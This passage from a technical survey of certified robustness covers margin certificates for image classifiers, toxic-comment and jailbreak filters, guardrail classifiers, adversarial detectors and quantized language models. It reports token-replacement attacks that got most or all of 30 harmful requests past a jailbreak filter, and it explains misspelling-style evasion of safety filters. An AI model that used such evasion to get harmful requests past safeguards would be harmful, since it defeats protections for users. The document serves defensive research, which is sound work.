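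For CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 108/255, limited resources are the better explanation for most of the loss, because the classes are far apart and more data helps. Removing the loss could still take more data and computation than is feasible. Brau and colleagues describe a study in which networks trained against attacks, without certificates, reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 using 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The study's fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and approaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

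## Using the condition for text safety filters and compressed models

The margin condition works for any decision that depends on a gap between scores, as long as there is a bound on how much the gap can change. A safety filter that blocks a message when its score exceeds a threshold has the two-class form described earlier. Changing a model's weights, as compression does, changes its logits just as changing its input does. Text is harder than images because there is no obvious sense in which two messages are a distance of 0.1 apart.

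### A filter that reads one word at a time

Language models turn each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. One way to define a perturbation budget for text is to let every number in every embedding change by up to $\delta$. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses this budget to certify a small filter for toxic comments. The filter is a linear state-space model, which reads the text token by token and keeps a short list of numbers, the state $h_t$. With $u_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, the state and the final score are

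$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad s = C h_T + D u_T,$$

and the filter calls the comment toxic if $s > 0$.

The certifier tracks an interval for each number in the state. Let $r_t$ be half the width of the widest interval, and let $\|A\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most $\|A\|_\infty$ and adds uncertainty from the new token:

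$$r_t \le \|A\|_\infty\, r_{t-1} + \delta \|B\|_\infty.$$

If $\|A\|_\infty < 1$, then $r_t$ never exceeds $\delta\|B\|_\infty/(1 - \|A\|_\infty)$, however long the text is. Otherwise, the bound on $r_t$ grows without limit as the text gets longer. After 64 tokens, the bound is 62 times $\delta\|B\|_\infty$ if $\|A\|_\infty = 0.999$ and about 2,900 times $\delta\|B\|_\infty$ if $\|A\|_\infty = 1.091$.

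Those norms come from two filters that Thapliyal trained, one with a penalty of 0.1 times the amount by which $\|A\|_\infty$ exceeds 1 and one without it. Both filters had a state of eight numbers and were trained on 10,000 online comments. The table shows the certified shares for 600 other comments.

| Largest change $\delta$ | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
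| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 12.7% |

The denominator is the number of correctly classified comments, not all 600, so these are not certified accuracies. For toxic comments alone, the penalty raised the share at 0.0001 from 24.2% to 58.8%. Those percentages match 8 of 33 comments and 20 of 34, and such small samples make them imprecise.

### Small margins or wide intervals

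Thapliyal concludes that small margins, rather than a loose bound, limit the certified fraction. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of 0.14, while at $\delta = 0.001$ the score could move by 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments. Thapliyal therefore recommends better features, more data or a loss that widens margins.

The conclusion depends on the claim that the intervals are exact for a linear model, which is not true in general. Suppose two numbers in the state both equal the same perturbed input, and the score is their difference. The score is always 0, but using a separate interval for each number gives a range of $\pm 2\delta$. The paper also lists as a limitation that a tighter bound could certify more comments, which would be impossible if the intervals were exact.

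The largest possible change in the score can be calculated exactly, because the score is a weighted sum of all the embeddings. The weights for token $t$ are $CA^{T-t}B$, plus $D$ for the last token. The largest change is $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights, as for any linear classifier under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Comparing this with the interval width would show how much of the shortfall comes from small margins.

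The condition $\|A\|_\infty < 1$ is sufficient but not necessary for the score interval to stay bounded, although the paper calls it both. The matrix with rows $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has a norm of 1.5, but its powers shrink to zero, so the influence of early tokens fades and the interval stays bounded.

### From embeddings to words

A budget of 0.0001 is too small to cover a typing error. Thapliyal measured the distances between word embeddings and found that even $\delta = 0.001$ covers only the closest pairs of synonyms. The budget is also the wrong kind for text, since it allows a tiny change to every word, while an attacker replaces a few words completely.

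In a linear recurrence, replacing the word at position $t$ changes the score by $CA^{T-t}B$ times the change in the embedding, so a certifier could handle replacements directly. For each position, it would find the largest fall in the score over a list of permitted replacements. The sum of the $k$ largest falls is the most that $k$ replacements can lower the score. If the score is 0.14 and the largest falls are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, any two permitted replacements leave the decision unchanged, but three could change it.

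Thapliyal also built a larger filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. This filter is nonlinear, so the proof does not cover it. An attack that shifted the embeddings by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm changed none of 20 decisions. But an attack that replaced whole tokens, using only the filter's score, got 93% of 30 plainly worded harmful requests past the filter. A token attack that also used gradients got all 30 past.

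A logistic regression on the average embedding detected harmful prompts at least as well as this jailbreak filter. The regression also has an exact certificate, which the filter lacks. If every embedding entry moves by at most $\delta$, so does every entry of the average, and the regression's score moves by at most $\delta$ times the sum of its absolute weights. The paper defends the recurrent design by claiming that the regression cannot be certified, which is incorrect.

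### Counting edits

The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The strings "bomb" and "b0mb" are one edit apart, as are "bomb" and "bo mb". Inserting a space near the start of a long message shifts every later character, so most positions would differ in a position-by-position comparison.

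Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute Lipschitz constants with respect to this distance for convolutional text classifiers. The constant limits how far the gap between two logits moves per edit. A text that is $k$ edits away can be reached one edit at a time, so it is enough to bound the effect of a single edit on every possible text. The decision is then safe against $k$ edits if, for every rival class $j$,

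$$F_c(x) - F_j(x) > k\,L_{cj}.$$

With a gap of 1.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 per edit, two edits can reduce the gap by at most 1.0, so the decision cannot change. Three edits could reduce it by up to 1.5, so the bound no longer guarantees the decision.

Convolutions suit this distance because each output depends on only a few neighbouring characters. With a window of three characters, one replacement changes at most three outputs. If the network sums its outputs over the whole text, shifting the rest of the message doesn't change the sum. Abad Rocamora and colleagues train their networks to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a certificate takes one forward pass. In a transformer, one changed character can affect the output at every position, and ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

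Edit distance does not measure meaning. Deleting four characters turns "do not enter" into "do enter", while replacing "kill" with "murder" takes six edits. A certificate for two edits protects against misspellings and inserted symbols but not against paraphrase.

### What "certified coverage" means for guardrails

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the problem of distances between texts by verifying only a classifier's last layer. They trained three guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a language model, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then collected each classifier's internal features for 10,000 toxic texts and tried to prove that the last layer flags every point in the region these features occupy.

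If the region is a box in which feature $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest possible score before the sigmoid is $\sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$, where $w_i$ are the layer's weights and $b$ is its bias. The proof failed for every classifier because a box contained a point below the blocking threshold. But some of the toxic texts themselves had probabilities as low as 0.002 to 0.07, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the texts must contain these misses, so its failure adds nothing to what ordinary testing shows.

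The paper's other method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features. *Certified coverage* is the share of this fitted distribution that the classifier would flag. When each classifier's threshold was set to balance missed toxic texts against false alarms, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

These percentages differ from the certified fractions discussed so far because they involve no perturbation budget, and a point that barely clears the threshold counts as much as one far above it. They also describe points sampled from a fitted distribution, not actual texts. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in a separate test, but its coverage is 80%. Part of the difference may come from the fit, which ignored correlations between Llama's features.

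Coverage also depends on the threshold. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its coverage from 55% to 100%, but also raised the number of harmless texts it flagged from 6 to 59 out of 100.

### Protecting only one class

Lowering a filter's blocking threshold also enlarges certified radii. Attackers want harmful messages to pass and rarely gain from having harmless ones blocked, so only decisions to block need certificates. A blocked message with score $F(x)$ has certified radius $(F(x) - t)/L$, where $t$ is the threshold. With $L = 1$, lowering $t$ by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the radius of every message already blocked, but the filter then blocks more harmless messages.

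Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use this asymmetry to do without a global bound on the slope. Their scores are built from *convex* functions, which never fall below any of their tangents. The slope at the input therefore limits how fast the score can fall at any distance, and the radius for a convex score is

$$r(x) = \frac{F(x) - t}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_*},$$

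where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the conjugate of the input norm.

For example, let $F(x) = x^2 - 1$ and $t = 0$. At $x = 3$ the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. The radius is valid even though $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant over the whole line. Lowering $t$ to −0.5 increases the radius to 1.42 and shrinks the harmless region from (−1, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71).

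The formula certifies only inputs in the blocked class. At the harmless input $x = 0$, for example, the slope is 0, but the score still rises above the threshold once $x$ moves by more than 1. A convex score also forces the harmless region to be convex, which is too simple for most data. The method therefore first passes the input through a map with a known Lipschitz constant and divides the radius by that constant.

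### Rejecting inputs with small margins

So far the certificate has protected a clean input, but a deployed filter receives inputs that someone may already have altered. Suppose a clean input $x$ has class $c$, and an altered input $\hat{x}$ within an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ has class $j$. The gap between the two logits is at least $m(x)$ in favour of $c$ at one end and at least $m(\hat{x})$ in favour of $j$ at the other. It has therefore moved by at least the sum of the two margins, which gives

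$$m(x) + m(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon.$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this inequality in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* to build a detector that rejects any input with a margin below $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. If $L$ is a valid Lipschitz bound, the detector rejects every successful attack within the budget $\varepsilon$ without needing the clean input.

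The detector accepts exactly the inputs that the margin condition certifies, so the share of clean inputs it rejects is one minus the certified fraction. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test with SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, it rejected 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. The paper contrasts these figures with a detector that rejects images whose certified radius is below the budget, which rejected 59.0% at 0.3. With the same network and constant, the two rules are the same test, so the difference must come from the set-up and is not evidence that either rule is better.

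Ordinary networks have no useful global Lipschitz constant, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate one for each input by searching for a nearby input of another class and measuring how fast the margin falls on the way. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.1, this detector rejected all the successful attacks they tried, but also 29.5% of clean images. At a budget of 0.5 it rejected 92.7% of clean images, so it was hardly usable. They also attacked the detector itself by searching for wrong answers with the largest possible margin, and up to 2.8% of these attempts succeeded on ImageNet.

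They call 76% of the rejected attacks at 0.1 formally certified. An attack counts as certified if the estimated constant was at least as large as the slope between the altered image and the original. Checking this requires the original image, and the result covers only that attack, not others on the same image. For an ordinary network, the percentage therefore describes past tests and does not guarantee that the detector will catch the next attack.

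### Edits to a compressed model's weights

Compression often uses *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Someone may then want to set some of the weights to zero, or to know whether the model would tolerate memory faults that flip the weights' signs. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) applies the margin test to such changes in the output layer, which computes one logit for each possible next token.

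Let $c_{kj}$ be the weight that connects feature $j$ to logit $k$, and let $v_j$ be the largest size of feature $j$ on a fixed list of inputs. Changing the weight to $a$ moves logit $k$ by at most $|a - c_{kj}|\,v_j$. If $J_k$ is the set of weights in row $k$ that may change, all the edits together move logit $k$ by at most

$$U_k = \sum_{j \in J_k} \max_a |a - c_{kj}|\,v_j.$$

No combination of permitted edits changes the prediction if the winner $w$ leads each rival $k$ by more than $U_w + U_k$. This is the certificate with separate intervals. It is less conservative here than for input perturbations, because the rows have separate weights, so one set of edits can lower the winner's score while raising a rival's.

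For example, suppose all weights are 1 or −1, so flipping a sign changes a weight by 2. Two editable weights in the winner's row multiply features of size at most 0.1 and 0.05, and one in the rival's row multiplies a feature of size at most 0.2. Then $U_w = 0.3$ and $U_k = 0.4$, so a lead of 1.2 survives all eight combinations of flips. Flipping another weight in the rival's row, with a feature of size at most 0.3, could remove another 0.6. That flip is safe alone, but all four together could remove 1.3, which is more than the lead, so testing the edits one at a time is not enough.

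For a GPT-2 model whose output weights were reduced to signs, this method found 50,623 signs that could flip in any combination without changing a prediction on 23,735 pieces of text. The model's cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, affects the features and therefore the margins. When Eamaz and Soltanalian compressed the cache in five ways, 38,783 of the signs remained safe to flip in all five.

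These proofs cover only the listed texts. For new text, the paper gives a statistical bound. In OLMoE, a larger model, 27,550 editable weights were chosen and then tested on 8,192 fresh pieces of text under two cache settings. The test failed on four pieces under one setting and six under the other, which bounds the probability of a changed prediction on new text of the same kind at 0.22% and 0.26%, respectively.

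The certificate for edits is always relative to the compressed model before the edits, not the original model. On GPT-2, one compressed cache agreed with the 16-bit version on 95.8% of predictions, and the certificate does not cover the 4.2% where they disagreed.

The same test can certify that compression leaves a prediction unchanged. Suppose a developer rounds the output weights to the nearest multiple of 0.02, so that each changes by at most 0.01. If the absolute values of the features for some input add up to 40, each logit moves by at most 0.4 and the gap between two logits by at most 0.8. A prediction with a margin of 1.2 cannot change, while one with a margin of 0.5 may. Rounding earlier layers also changes the features, so the certifier has to bound the error layer by layer, as Murray's certifier does for floating-point rounding.
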